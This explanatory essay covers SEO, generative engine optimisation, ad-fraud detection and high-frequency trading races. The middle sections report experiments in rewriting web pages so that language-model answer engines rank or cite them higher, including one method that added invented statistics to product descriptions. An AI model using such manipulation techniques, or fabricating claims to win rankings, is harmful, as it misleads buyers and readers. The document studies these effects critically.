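Search engine optimisation, or SEO, is anything publishers do to rank higher in search results, from adding descriptive headings to building link farms. Most of it is legitimate. *Is Google Getting Worse?* (Bevendorff, Wiegmann and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate that at least 80% of web pages use some form of SEO.

Suppose two sites review kettles, and each visit earns $1. The better site ranks first and gets 700 visits a month, while the other gets 300. If the worse site can take first place by spending $100 a month on optimisation, it earns $400 more and keeps $300 of that. The better site loses $400 a month, so it has good reason to spend $100 a month itself if that wins first place back. Readers then see the original order, and the two sites together are $200 a month poorer.

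That is offsetting spending, and if the better site uses software for the work, it is also defensive adoption. The effort required varies enormously. A small site may only need a free plugin, but one that loses its position in a ranking update may have to take time away from testing kettles to review and rewrite years of articles, without knowing which of them caused the problem.

Optimisation may also make pages worse. Bevendorff and colleagues cite a user study of medical websites in which people thought the more optimised pages showed less expertise. This may only mean that commercial sites optimise more than hospitals do.

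### A year of product searches

Bevendorff and colleagues tested the common complaint that Google's results were getting worse. They wrote 7,392 queries of the form "best headphones" or "best anvils", using two public lists of product categories. They collected the top 20 results for each query from Bing, DuckDuckGo and Startpage, a service that passes on Google's results. They did this in August 2022 and then about every two weeks from October 2022 to September 2023. For comparison, they also ran the queries on ChatNoir, a simple research engine that matches words in a fixed collection of 200 million popular pages.

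They looked especially at affiliate links, which earn the publisher a commission when a reader buys something. These appeared on 29% of the pages from Google and 42% of those from Bing, compared with 18% from ChatNoir and just over 2% of the whole collection. On average, higher-ranked pages had more affiliate links, were longer, and had more headings and more repetitive wording. These averages cover millions of results, and none of the features could predict where a particular page would rank.

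The comparison with ChatNoir makes the commercial engines look somewhat worse than they are. ChatNoir also returned fewer of the reviews that the queries were meant to find, which made up 39% of its results and 54% of Google's. Relative to the number of reviews, affiliate pages were only a little more common on Google. An affiliate link also doesn't make a review bad, since careful testers need an income too.

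The hand classification of sites is harder to dismiss. Of the 45 sites that were at some point among the most frequent in Google's results, 7 mass-produced superficial reviews and 4 were outright spam. Only one was a dedicated review site that actually tested products, although some of the 14 magazines did too. On DuckDuckGo, whose results closely resembled Bing's, 19 of 62 sites were spam.

Google made eleven substantial ranking updates during the year. Spam sites often vanished within two weeks of an update, and the number of affiliate links on the most heavily monetised pages dropped. Between updates, affiliate pages slowly regained their positions. Bing's figure for these pages fell by almost 70% between February and August 2023, but Bevendorff and colleagues couldn't tell whether Microsoft had acted or Google's updates had driven the spammers out of business. Google's results contained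 somewhat less affiliate spam at the end of the year than at the start, while vocabulary became more repetitive on all the engines. At least for product reviews, the study found that Google's improvements wore off and had to be repeated, not that its results were getting steadily worse.

### Rules against mass production

In March 2024, Google changed its ranking and introduced policies against three practices, which it described in *What web creators should know about our March 2024 core update* (2024). The first, "scaled content abuse", is producing pages in bulk to manipulate rankings, whether software or people write them. The second is buying a lapsed domain to exploit its old reputation, and the third is placing poor content on a respected site to exploit that site's reputation. Bevendorff and colleagues had seen signs of the last two, including spam on domains whose previous owners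 had probably sold or lost them.

Google's rule on bulk content doesn't forbid AI, so an honest publisher may use it. This is sensible, because having a human author doesn't make a bad article any better. But Google then has to judge the publisher's purpose, which is harder to detect than automation.

Search Engine Journal's *Google March 2024 Core Update* (2024) reported that Google aimed to reduce low-quality, unoriginal content in its results by 40%. Google later put the reduction at 45%, according to Swipe Insight's *Four Major Trends from Google's March Core & Spam Updates* (2024), which also noted that many informational sites funded by advertising had lost visibility. Google hasn't given outsiders a way to check the figure. *Data Voids and Warning Banners on Google Search* (2025) independently measured search results over a period in which Google completed three core updates and two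 spam updates. It found that the updates had no large effect on the average quality of the domains in the results, though an average can hide changes for particular kinds of query. Only 36% of the pages that Google returned for a query in October 2023 were still there in March 2024, so publishers faced a lot of risk even though average quality had not visibly improved.

Google released further spam updates in August and September 2026. Their effect has become harder for outsiders to check, because Google has reportedly been sending altered results to software it suspects of tracking rankings. *User First Intelligence* (2026) cites trade-press reports that this affected 8% of one tracker's result pages from mid-September, and that Ahrefs, which sells such tools, put the figure between 5% and 20%. Researchers who collect results automatically, as Bevendorff and colleagues did, could easily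 be sent altered results too.

### Optimising for AI answers

AI answer engines such as ChatGPT's search and Perplexity retrieve a few pages and use a language model to write an answer that cites them. Because readers may never visit those pages, some publishers block AI crawlers or ask for payment. Others try to get the model to cite them more, a practice that *GEO* (Aggarwal, Kalyan and colleagues, 2023) named generative engine optimisation.

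Their paper is the source of the widely repeated claim that it raises visibility "by up to 40%". For each query, they gave GPT-3.5 the text of Google's top five results and had it write an answer. Then they rewrote one of the five pages, for instance by adding quotations or statistics, and had GPT-3.5 answer again. They measured the share of the answer's words attributed to the page, counting words near the top more heavily. With five pages sharing each answer, the average share was 19.3%. Adding quotations raised it to 27.2%, an increase of 41%.

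Martinez (2026) points out in *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines*, a survey of 45 studies, that the rewritten page was already among the five. The experiment therefore didn't test whether rewriting helps an engine find a page. It also involved no clicks, and the method didn't ensure that added statistics were true. Because the shares add up to 100%, the other pages lose whatever one page gains. When Aggarwal and colleagues added citations to all five pages at once, the page that Google had ranked fifth gained 115% and the first lost 30%. They saw this as an opportunity for small publishers, which it is if the fifth page deserved more attention, but they didn't measure that.

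*C-SEO Bench* (Puerto, Gubri and colleagues, 2025) tested whether similar rewriting made a model cite a page earlier in its answer, using about 1,900 queries and 16,000 documents on shopping, video games, books, news, debates and general questions. Only 3 of 54 combinations of method and subject produced a significant improvement with GPT-4o-mini, and none did with Claude 3.5 Haiku. For retail products, the best rewriting moved a page's citation up 0.36 places on average. Moving the unchanged page to the top of the list given to the model moved its citation up 2.77 places, so conventional search ranking still mattered much more.

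They also varied how many of ten competing pages used the best methods. The average gain per adopter shrank steadily as more adopted, and approached zero when all ten did, because ten pages can't all move up the same list. But a publisher that decides not to adopt the methods can still lose places. The average gain doesn't measure this loss, because it compares an adopter's position with the one it had when nobody optimised. If nine pages each move up by a tenth of a place on average, the tenth drops by nine-tenths of a place.

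*Do GEO Gains Survive the Live Web?* (Kong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives some idea of that penalty in current models. The researchers published web pages for 80 invented brands, each with six products that had identical specifications and almost identical prices. One product kept its original description and reviews, and the other five had theirs rewritten, each by a different method. The researchers gave the pages' addresses to three answer engines and asked for a ranking. They also gave the text directly to several models, including Claude. If the rankings were random, each version would come first 17% of the time and have an average rank of 3.5. The most successful method, CORE, repeatedly revises a text according to how models ranked earlier versions.

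| System | CORE version first | Original first | Original's average rank out of 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT with GPT-6 | 76% | 3% | 5.3 |
| Gemini 3.6 | 66% | 10% | 4.9 |
| Grok | 68% | 0% | 5.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 (text only) | 3% | 45% | 1.9 |

On all three answer engines, the untouched version had the worst average rank of the six. A seller who saw these results would have a strong reason to rewrite even an honest product description. The results also suggest that methods that learn from a model's own rankings can work, even though simple recipes failed in *C-SEO Bench*.

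The size of the effect is less certain. The original descriptions came from a template, so they were probably duller than a real seller's, and CORE's final rounds of revision had used feedback from ChatGPT. The order of the links also affected the results. With equal prices, CORE's share of first places on Gemini was 83% when the order was random, but 24% and 29% in two fixed orders. Claude's preference for the original suggests that this kind of rewriting does not work on every model, and a publisher who optimises for one system may do worse on another.

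### Whether rankers prefer machine-written text

Publishers might have to use AI for another reason. Many search systems use neural retrievers, which turn queries and pages into lists of numbers and look for pages whose numbers lie close to the query's. Several experiments have found that such retrievers favour a passage written by a language model over a human passage with the same meaning. If commercial engines did this, a person who writes well would still gain by having a model paraphrase the result. (Language models that judge text can show a related self-preference, which matters in résumé screening.)

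*Perplexity Trap* (2025) attributed the bias to perplexity, a measure of how hard a text is for a language model to predict. Machine-written text tends to be predictable, and the paper argued that retrievers wrongly score predictable text as more relevant. *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval* (2026) found that the preferences depended on the training data and that perplexity did not adequately explain them. Training on MS MARCO, a popular collection of search queries and passages, consistently produced a bias towards machine-written text, and training on machine-written collections strengthened it. Training on another collection, NQ320K, shifted the preference towards human writing, and training on a third collection had no consistent effect.

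*Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (2026) proposes that retrievers learn to use superficial features of a text as a shortcut, because those features happen to go along with relevance in the training examples, and that machine-written text has more of them. If so, a search engine's owner could reduce the bias by choosing different training data. These experiments used research retrievers, and commercial engines combine many other signals, so the results are weak grounds for telling publishers to replace human prose with machine-written text.

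### Better rankings and better information

Optimisation can also help readers. If the only good repair manual for an old washing machine exists as scanned images, a search engine may not be able to read it. Adding the text, a clear title and the model number lets people find it, so they get a manual they didn't have before and its owner gets more visitors. But if search engines can already read ten equally good manuals, further work on any of them only changes which one people see first.

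The research best supports the first kind of optimisation. Martinez finds that the most reliable influences on whether a model cites a page are its relevance to the question and a high position among the retrieved pages. Martinez recommends making pages relevant, verifiable, clearly structured and easy to retrieve, which is mostly good publishing practice. Rewriting a page for the model can even reduce its citations. In SAGEO Arena, a test with 171,003 documents that included the retrieval stage, optimising the body text made pages about 9% less likely to be among the first 20 retrieved and reduced final citations by 6%.

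There is much less evidence about whether optimisation brings more visitors, and even less about whether those visitors learn more. At one site in Martinez's survey, visits from ChatGPT rose 5.7-fold across optimised and unoptimised pages combined, but visits to the unoptimised pages alone rose 3.5-fold as ChatGPT grew. After allowing for that growth, the study estimated that optimisation had multiplied visits by 1.8, but a check using a false start date could not rule out chance.

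The experiment by Kong and colleagues separates rank from usefulness most clearly, because the six products were the same. Changing their order could not get any buyer a better product, so all the rewriting was wasted effort from the buyer's point of view. For the same reason, the experiment could not have detected a benefit from making a good product easier to find. Some rewriting also did harm. One method, whose instructions permitted hypothetical data, added numbers that the specifications didn't support, such as an "18% improvement in heat retention", to all 80 of its descriptions.

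An automatic check caught these inventions, and moving the products it flagged to the bottom of the ranking cut that method's share of first places on ChatGPT from 7.5% to zero. But the check found a fault in only one of CORE's 80 descriptions, and CORE's share of first places rose from 82.5% to 86.3%. Penalising false claims in this way can still leave sellers competing to word true ones so that the model ranks their products higher.

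## Advertising fraud and the industry that detects it, from the 2000s

Publishers compete for search rankings largely because advertisers pay them to show ads to visitors. Dishonest publishers can skip the competition and use bots as visitors. The gatekeepers are the companies that run the ad auctions and the firms that advertisers hire to check the results.

### How bots earn money from ads

When someone opens a web page, the publisher's software offers the ad space to an ad exchange, which runs an auction. The exchange sends a bid request to software that buys for advertisers. The request usually contains the page's address and the visitor's IP address, and often the "user agent", a line of text in which the browser identifies itself. The buying software has a fraction of a second to respond. The winning ad appears as the page finishes loading, without anyone having reviewed the sale.

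Advertisers usually pay for display and video ads per thousand views, and for search ads per click. If a site shows four ads on each page at $2 per thousand views, a million page loads by bots cost advertisers $8,000. Intermediaries keep part of this, and the publisher profits if the bots cost less than the rest. Search engines also place ads on other websites and share the income with the owners, who can therefore earn money from fake clicks too.

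Paying only for completed sales would remove most of the incentive to fake clicks. But Wilbur and Zhu (2009) pointed out in *Click Fraud* that advertisers would then have a reason to hide sales from whoever was owed a commission.

### Whether a search engine gains from click fraud

Wilbur and Zhu asked whether a search engine has any reason to prevent fake clicks when it gets paid for every one that goes undetected. In their model, two advertisers bid for one position, and the winner pays the loser's bid for each click.

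Suppose 1,000 real customers will click on an ad during a month, and each is worth $3 to one advertiser and $2 to the other. Without fraud, the first advertiser wins the ad position and pays $2 per click, so the search engine earns $2,000. If there are also 250 fake clicks and both advertisers expect them, a fifth of all clicks are worthless, so both bid a fifth less, $2.40 and $1.60. The winner then pays $1.60 for each of 1,250 clicks, and the search engine still earns $2,000.

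Eric Schmidt, then Google's chief executive, had made a similar argument in 2006, when he called letting click fraud happen a "perfect economic solution". Google paid $90 million that July to settle a lawsuit over click fraud. The argument also leaves out honest publishers. If all the clicks come from partner sites that keep half the price, the honest sites that used to earn $1,000 now earn $800, and the fraudster gets the other $200.

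The result changes when advertisers can't predict the fraud. Suppose there will be either no fake clicks or 500, with equal probability. The weaker advertiser can now bid slightly more, $1.67, because if it won, it could limit its loss by capping its budget at 1,000 clicks. The stronger advertiser earns too much from the position to risk losing it, so it sets no cap and pays $1.67 for every click, real or fake. The search engine's average income rises to about $2,083.

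However, if the position is worth $2 per customer to both advertisers, the winner caps its budget. Both bid only $1.33, and the search engine's income falls to $1,333. The drop is steep partly because the model lets the loser take over the position for free once the winner's budget runs out. A search engine therefore has a strong reason to fight fraud on a generic search term, where many similar firms compete, and less reason to fight it on a hotel chain's own name.

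Other models are more favourable to the industry. Mungamuru and Weis (2008), in *Competition and Fraud in Online Advertising Markets*, concluded that ad networks have an incentive to fight fraud aggressively, and Asdemir, Yurtseven and Yahya (2008), in *An Economic Model of Click Fraud in Publisher Networks*, found that search engines benefit from better filtering. Wilbur and Zhu's model has a single search engine, so advertisers can't move to a competitor with less fraud, and the model probably overstates how much the search engine profits from fraud. But they also identified a problem that competition doesn't solve, which is that a search engine can't explain exactly how it detects fake clicks without helping fraudsters avoid detection, so advertisers have to trust it. They recommended that a neutral third party audit the detection.

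Two remedies depend less on detection. Wilbur and Zhu showed that paying websites a share of ad revenue, instead of a fixed sum per click, reduces fraud somewhat, because fake clicks lower advertisers' bids and therefore the website's income. The effect is small when thousands of sites carry the same ads. In *Deterring Online Advertising Fraud Through Optimal Payment in Arrears*, Edelman (2009) proposed paying partners later, so that the advertiser has more time to discover fraud and can withhold payment when it does.

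### Methbot and 3ve

In December 2016 the security company White Ops, now called HUMAN Security, exposed an operation it named Methbot. According to US prosecutors, the operators rented more than 1,900 servers in data centres, leased over 650,000 IP addresses and registered them to look like home connections. Their software loaded video ads on fake pages made to look like parts of more than 5,000 real websites, and imitated a person moving a mouse and scrolling.

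A second operation, 3ve (pronounced "Eve"), used more than 1.7 million computers infected with malware. Much of its traffic therefore came from the IP addresses of real homes and offices, which made it harder to block. Google, White Ops and other companies helped the FBI shut it down in 2018.

That November, prosecutors charged eight men over the two schemes, five of whom were still at large. A jury convicted Methbot's leader, Aleksandr Zhukov, in 2021, and a judge sentenced him to ten years in prison. Prosecutors put advertisers' payments at more than $7 million for Methbot and more than $29 million for 3ve. White Ops had estimated that Methbot was taking $3 million to $5 million a day, which would have exceeded the prosecutors' two-year total in less than three days. White Ops had multiplied an estimated 200–300 million views a day by typical ad prices, whereas prosecutors presumably counted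 only payments they could document. The true figure may lie between the two, but an estimate based on traffic can be far higher than the amount anyone can trace.

### Filtering before the bid and deducting afterwards

Both operations produced invalid traffic, the industry's term for ad views or clicks that shouldn't count. The Media Rating Council, a US body that accredits audience measurement companies, divides it into general and sophisticated invalid traffic. Companies can identify general invalid traffic by routine means, such as lists of known bots and data centres. It includes search engine crawlers, which aren't meant to defraud anyone and are identified as bots in their user agent. Sophisticated invalid traffic takes advanced analysis to identify and includes bots that pose as people.

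A company can filter either category before bidding on an ad slot or after the ad is served. Pre-bid filtering stops the advertiser from bidding when the visitor looks like a bot. Post-serve filtering lets the ad appear and later removes the view from the number the advertiser pays for. The Media Rating Council requires post-serve filtering of general invalid traffic, but it doesn't require pre-bid filtering and discourages it in several cases.

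There are some good reasons to wait. Google told AdExchanger, for its article *Adalytics*, that it sometimes lets an ad appear to avoid alerting a fraudster, or to collect more evidence and avoid a false positive. These reasons apply mainly to disguised bots and are much weaker for bots that identify themselves.

### Ads for bots that declared themselves

In March 2025 Adalytics, a company that analyses advertisers' data, published a report on pre-bid filtering. Studies of bot detection usually have the problem that nobody knows for certain which visitors were bots. Adalytics' *On pre-bid bot detection and filtration* avoided this by using records of visits that bots had made for harmless purposes. There were three datasets, which together covered more than seven years and over two million websites:

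- HTTP Archive, a research project, visits millions of pages a month from Google's data centres. Its bot declares itself, and has been on the industry's list of known bots since 2013.
- URLScan.io checks web addresses for security threats. Its bot often identifies itself as an ordinary browser.
- An anonymous company visits about seven million websites a month, also without declaring that it is a bot.

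The records showed ads from thousands of advertisers, including the US Navy and healthcare.gov. Code in some ads suggested that the advertiser was paying specifically to avoid bots. The code in the Navy's ads, for example, referred to a bot-avoidance service from DoubleVerify, one of the two main companies that check ads for advertisers.

Adalytics had the most detailed data on the other company, Integral Ad Science (IAS), because an IAS tool for publishers shows whether it has classified a visitor as a bot. In a sample from 2022 to 2024, the tool labelled HTTP Archive's declared bot as human 17% of the time according to the report's summary, or 16% according to its results section. The figure for URLScan.io's bot was 77%, in a sample of more than 1,200 websites from 2019 to 2024. The errors were uneven. HTTP Archive's bot visited the *Washington Post*'s site every month for 32 months, and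 the tool labelled it human in 22 of them. During a single visit to a Swiss news site, the tool labelled URLScan.io's bot as a bot 40 times and as human 17 times.

Bots were sometimes served ads even after they had been correctly detected. In April 2023 the IAS tool identified a bot on Tripadvisor's Singapore site, but the bot still received an Air New Zealand ad whose code referred to IAS's fraud filter. Any of several companies between the detector and the auction could have ignored the warning or failed to pass it on.

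AdExchanger's *Verification Providers Missed Easy-To-Spot Bots, Says Adalytics. What Went Wrong?* collected possible explanations from people in the industry. Buying platforms may not pass on the user agent, which the bidding standard recommends including but doesn't require. A former IAS employee had seen the company run its detection on only half of the ads. Companies may also hesitate to block data centres because a VPN hides a person's own address and can make them appear to be in one. That doesn't explain why they missed HTTP Archive's bot, which doesn't share its addresses with VPN users.

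Some publishers block visitors that identify themselves as bots. When Adalytics set an ordinary browser to identify itself as HTTP Archive's bot, Reuters and the *Wall Street Journal* blocked it, while the *Washington Post* and *New York Times* still showed it ads. Publishers can therefore act on a bot's declaration, though they lose some revenue in the short term by doing so.

### DoubleVerify's reply

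DoubleVerify's *Statement on Adalytics' GIVT Report* (2025) called the findings inaccurate and misleading. It said that the company had correctly identified the bot in every example it received before publication, and that it removes bot views from the counts used to bill advertisers. The Media Rating Council also objected that Adalytics had examined only pre-bid filtering, when the industry relies on deductions afterwards.

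DoubleVerify then sued Adalytics for false advertising and defamation. It alleges that at least 62 of the report's 115 screenshots of ads had no apparent connection to its customers, and that customers whose ads were shown to bots may not have bought its pre-bid service. In April 2026 the court let most of the claims proceed (Tushnet, 2026, *despite some skepticism, court mostly allows adtech vendor's disparagement claims against competitor*). The ruling doesn't settle who is right, because at that stage the judge had to treat DoubleVerify's allegations as true.

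Adalytics showed that many ads went to bots, some of which had declared themselves. It didn't show how often this happens, and it warned against drawing conclusions about scale or blame. DoubleVerify says that its pre-bid service stops 99% of general invalid traffic. If 30 million of 100 million ad opportunities came from such bots, a filter that worked exactly as advertised would still let through 300,000, enough to produce many screenshots of ads served to bots. The IAS percentages measure the failure rate of a publisher's tool, not of the pre-bid service that advertisers buy.

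The evidence about billing is weaker. Adalytics wrote that clients' records and invoices suggested that advertisers had paid for ads shown to declared bots, but its published results come entirely from public data, which contain no invoices. According to MediaPost's *DoubleVerify Can Proceed With Suit Against Adalytics, Judge Rules* (2026), Adalytics later argued in court that its report had never stated or implied that DoubleVerify's customers were billed for specific ads. DoubleVerify's evidence comes from its own records, which outsiders can't inspect. Settling the matter would require matching individual bot visits to advertisers' final bills.

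Even a full deduction leaves the customer with some costs. For malicious bots, DoubleVerify notifies the customer, who has to seek a refund from the publisher. Jay Friedman, who runs the ad agency Goodway Group, told AdExchanger that refunds from the checking companies don't cover the ads themselves, the data or the other costs of a campaign. Customers who pay extra for pre-bid filtering are paying to keep their ads away from bots, so a later deduction is not quite the service they bought.

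### Estimates from 0.6% to 40%

Most estimates of the size of advertising fraud come from companies that sell protection against it. For example, PPC Land (2026) reports estimates from DoubleVerify, Piracy Monitor's *Invalid ad traffic for 2025 estimated at $63B globally* (2026) reports estimates from the click-fraud protection company Lunio, and EMARKETER's *AI-powered ad fraud distorts campaign data as invalid traffic hits 40%* (2026) reports estimates from Anura.

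| Company | Period | Invalid share | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DoubleVerify, its customers' campaigns | 2025 | 0.6% | Fraud and sophisticated invalid traffic, measured after the ad appeared |
| DoubleVerify, unprotected campaigns | 2025 | 2.8% | The same, without its filters |
| Lunio | 2025 | 8.5% | Anything without real intent, including accidental clicks |
| Anura | January 2026 | 26% | Invalid traffic worldwide |
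| Anura | June 2026 | 40% | The same |

Much of this gap could exist even if every company measured correctly. Suppose bots account for 400 of 1,000 ad opportunities, and a filter stops 396 of them before advertisers bid. A company that counts all 1,000 opportunities finds 40% invalid traffic, while one that counts only the 604 ads that advertisers bought finds 0.7%. A figure of 40% is not unusual for visits. The Arena Group, which publishes *Parade* and *Men's Journal*, withholds ads from about 40% of its traffic, and bots make up a large part of all web traffic.

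The share of visits doesn't translate directly into money, however. Advertisers don't pay for an ad when a filter turns the bot away. Lunio's estimate of $63 billion in losses is 8.5% of the estimated $740 billion spent on digital ads worldwide, and it assumes that every kind of spending suffers at the same rate. Anura's estimate for 2025 is $165 billion, more than a fifth of all spending.

Anura's increase is also hard to believe as a figure for all paid ads, and more likely describes the particular traffic it examined. If the valid share had dropped from 74% to 60% in five months, the average advertiser would have got about 19% fewer real views for the same money, and would probably have noticed. DoubleVerify's rate for the first quarter of 2026 was 0.5%, down 24% from a year before.

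DoubleVerify's low numbers leave out any bots that its detector mistakes for people. Its unprotected campaigns may also differ from its customers' campaigns in other ways, such as where the ads appear. For an advertiser who buys through filtered auctions, a loss in the low single digits seems more plausible than anything near 40%, but nobody has shown this with data that outsiders can check.

All three companies have an interest in their results. DoubleVerify benefits when its customers have less fraud than everyone else, while Lunio and Anura benefit when advertisers think they need more protection. The disagreement is old. In 2007 an association of advertisers and search companies estimated that 16.2% of paid clicks on search engines might be fraudulent. According to CCCOnline's *Search Engines, Ad Networks, and Fraud*, outside firms put the figure at nearly one in five in 2009, and Google,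 which was selling the clicks, adamantly denied it.

### Who gains when detection half works

Companies that check ads are paid whether or not they find a bot. DoubleVerify, for example, charges most advertisers a fixed fee per thousand ads measured. *DoubleVerify halts earnings calls until its $13.60 Nielsen sale closes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the company's revenue rose 9% in the third quarter of 2026, to $205.6 million, because it measured 11% more ads, though at a slightly lower fee. DoubleVerify would lose customers if its filter obviously didn't work, but a perfect and permanent solution to fraud would remove one of the main reasons to pay it. This doesn't mean that it lets bots through on purpose, and it also sells other services, such as keeping ads off unsuitable pages.

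DoubleVerify's own figures give a rough value for the fraud filter. The company assumes a price of $3 per thousand ads when it estimates waste. At that price, reducing fraud from 2.8% to 0.6% would save 6.6 cents per thousand ads, so an advertiser who cared only about fraud should pay no more than that for the filter. This is offsetting spending, since the fee buys no additional customers and only reduces the money lost to bots.

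Exchanges and ad networks also receive a share of the money spent on fraudulent traffic they fail to catch. Friedman told AdExchanger that advertisers pay the checking companies to absolve them of risk, and that agencies can blame those companies when a report like Adalytics' appears. A filter can protect advertisers and agencies from blame even if it misses many bots.

Stricter detection is only a partial answer to ad fraud, according to Chen, Kumar and Ray (2026) in *An Economic Analysis of Online Ad Fraud Deterrence*. They model an ad network that chooses how strictly to filter traffic and how much to pay publishers. A stricter filter catches more fraud but also rejects more honest traffic, so the network may have to pay more to keep honest publishers from leaving. Removing some dishonest publishers can also backfire. George Mason University's *Online ad fraud is a feature, not a bug*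 (2026) explains that the network may respond by relaxing its filter, and the remaining fraudsters then produce much more fake traffic.

Honest publishers compete with fake traffic that is cheap to produce, advertisers bid less for everyone's ad space, and publishers go unpaid for real readers whom detection software mistakes for bots. Advertisers lose money, and fraud also distorts the data they use to buy ads. Their bidding software buys more of whatever seems to produce clicks and sign-ups, so if bots supply those, it spends more on bots. In an extreme case, Anura found that 90% of the traffic on one buying platform was fraudulent.

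### Listing the authorised sellers

Methbot could sell space on well-known websites because buyers had no easy way to check who was entitled to sell it. The *Financial Times* found in 2017 that fraudsters were offering ad space on its site that it had never put up for sale, worth an estimated £1 million a month. That year the IAB Tech Lab, an industry standards body, introduced ads.txt to prevent this.

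A publisher places a public text file on its website that lists the companies and account numbers authorised to sell its ads. When a bid request is labelled as coming from that site, the buyer's software looks for the seller's account in the file and doesn't bid if it isn't there. Email's SPF standard works similarly, using a public list of the servers authorised to send a domain's mail. Neither requires anyone to judge whether a visitor or message looks suspicious.

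Because ads.txt checks a fact that the publisher controls, a fraudster can't get past it by imitating human behaviour more convincingly. It costs very little to run, and anyone can read the file. It can produce false positives, because a publisher that forgets to list a legitimate seller loses sales. But the publisher can find the mistake and add the missing line, whereas it usually can't find out why a bot detector has misclassified its readers.

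However, ads.txt is useful only if buyers check it and publishers are careful about whom they list. By May 2025 DoubleVerify was warning that fraudsters had found ways to exploit it. It also does nothing about bots that visit a genuine website, or about worthless sites that truthfully list their own sellers. In March 2026 DoubleVerify described AutoBait, a network of more than 200 sites that used language models to produce clickbait articles for about $2.25 each and collected tens of millions of ad views. Such sites can pass an ads.txt check without impersonating another publisher.

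## High-frequency trading and the race for speed, from 2005

Ad exchanges sell a slot before anyone can look at it, and stock exchanges match orders even faster. Until the early 2000s, people on trading floors and at desks arranged most financial trades. Computers then took over, and trading firms began competing to react to news in fewer milliseconds. Unlike spammers and ad fraudsters, the fast firms don't have to deceive anyone. They act on public information and send genuine orders. But they profit from prices that other firms haven't had time to change, so those firms have to buy speed too or charge their customers more.

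### How a posted price goes stale

An exchange keeps an order book for each share, which lists every standing offer to buy or sell at a stated price. Many of these offers come from market makers, firms that are willing to buy and sell at any time and profit from the difference in price. Suppose a share is worth 1,000 pence, and a market maker offers to buy it at 999 and sell it at 1,001. An investor who buys pays 1 penny more than the share is worth. This penny, called the half-spread, is the market maker's income from the trade.

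Then news raises the share's value to 1,010 pence. The offer to sell at 1,001 is now stale, and whoever accepts it first gains 9 pence at the market maker's expense. The market maker sends the exchange a message to cancel the offer while other firms send messages to accept it. The exchange processes messages one at a time, in the order they arrive, so only the first one counts. Traders call accepting a stale offer like this "sniping", and economists call it latency arbitrage, which means profit from reacting to public news faster than others can update their posted prices.

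The news is usually a change in some other price. When the future on the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, jumps in Chicago, the prices of funds in New York that track the index and of related securities around the world are out of date for an instant. American shares also trade on 16 exchanges and more than 50 other venues, so a new price on one can make the prices on all the others stale.

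Latency arbitrage is legal, and people disagree about whether it is abuse. *The Need for (Trading) Speed* (Romero, 2015) summarises the wider argument about high-frequency trading, the use of powerful computers to trade at very high speed. Defenders say it makes markets more efficient and makes it easier to buy and sell, while critics worry that it makes markets unstable and disadvantages investors who can't afford the equipment. Defenders of sniping can add that market makers know the risk when they post a price, and that snipers help to bring prices up to date. However, the market maker in the example was already trying to correct its price, so the sniper only gives other investors a correct price a tiny fraction of a second sooner.

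### Why investors pay for the race

Budish, Cramton and Shim (2013) argued in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* that the race for speed happens because exchanges process messages one at a time. Even if every firm learns the news at the same moment and reacts equally fast, one message is processed first, and its sender profits.

In their model, N firms are equally fast. One of them acts as market maker, and the other N − 1 wait to snipe. In each period, a investors arrive who want to buy or sell a share for reasons of their own, such as investing their savings, and each pays the half-spread h. The share's value jumps j times per period, and each jump offers an expected gain of g to whoever takes the stale price. Every firm has an equal chance of being first, so the market maker cancels in time in only one race out of N:

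Market maker's profit = ah − jg(N − 1)/N

Each sniper's profit = jg/N

Any firm can switch roles. If posting prices were more profitable than sniping, one of the snipers would offer investors a slightly better price and take over. If it were less profitable, the market maker would become a sniper. The two profits must therefore be equal, which gives

ah = jg

The market maker's income from investors has to equal the whole prize from sniping, including the part it saves by cancelling in time.

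Suppose 9 investors arrive in each period, each paying the half-spread h, and the asset's value jumps once, by 10 pence. A sniper's prize is the 10 pence minus the half-spread. Setting the investors' total payment equal to this prize gives 9h = 10 − h, so the half-spread is 1 penny and both amounts are 9 pence per period.

Suppose that being fast costs each firm 3 pence per period, for cables, computers and programmers. Each firm's share of the prize is 9/N pence, so firms keep entering until there are three. The market maker collects 9 pence from investors and loses an average of 6 to the two snipers, which leaves it with 3. Each sniper also wins an average of 3. All three firms have spent their 3 pence on speed, so they have used up the whole prize, and investors have paid for all of it. Tullock's contests with open entry have the same outcome.

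The number of firms doesn't appear in the equation for the half-spread. If speed cost only 1 penny per firm, nine firms would enter and still spend 9 pence in total, and investors would still pay 1 penny each. If the three original firms agreed to stop buying speed and could keep others out, each would keep its 3 pence. Budish and his co-authors therefore describe the race as a prisoner's dilemma. But such a truce would benefit only the firms, because the exchange would still process one message first and market makers would still need the same half-spread.

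Sniping also makes it more expensive to trade large amounts. A market maker that offers two shares at a stale price loses on both, but only some investors want two. If 3 of the 9 investors want a second share, the market maker has to charge a half-spread of 2.5 pence on it to break even (3 × 2.5 = 10 − 2.5).

The model leaves out every other cost of making a market. One of these is the risk of trading with someone who has private information, such as an investor who has worked out before anyone else that a company is in trouble. So although the half-spread in the example would fall to zero without sniping, in a real market it would only get smaller.

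### From 97 milliseconds to 7

Budish and his co-authors studied how the race had developed by comparing two securities that both follow the S&P 500: a future traded in Chicago and a fund traded in New York. Their prices move together almost perfectly over a day, an hour or a minute, but barely move together over ten milliseconds, because one price jumps first and the other takes a moment to follow. During that moment, a fast trader can buy the cheaper one and sell the more expensive one.

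The typical opportunity of this kind lasted 97 milliseconds in 2005 and only 7 milliseconds by 2011. The typical profit per opportunity stayed at about 0.08 index points for each unit traded. The number of opportunities rose and fell mainly with market volatility. This one pair of securities was worth an estimated $75 million a year.

Competition shortened the time available to earn the profit but didn't reduce the profit itself, as it would have in most businesses. The model predicts this because the profit comes from the exchange's rules and the movement of prices. The figures don't include what firms spent on speed, so each firm may well have kept less in 2011 than in 2005.

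Trading firms also bought access to a new cable. In 2010, Spread Networks finished a fibre-optic line between New York and Chicago, at an estimated cost of $300 million. Earlier cables had followed railway tracks and gone around mountains, but this one ran almost straight and cut the round trip from 16 milliseconds to 13. Firms active in both cities adopted it defensively. Budish and colleagues quote an industry observer who said, "anybody pinging both markets has to be on this line, or they're dead." By 2013 the cable was obsolete, because microwave links had cut the time to 8.5 milliseconds.

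### Counting the losers in London

An estimate for one pair of securities doesn't show how much the race costs the whole market. An exchange's usual records don't show it either, because they list only the orders that had an effect. They omit a firm's attempt to snipe if it arrives too late, so nobody can tell from them that there was a race.

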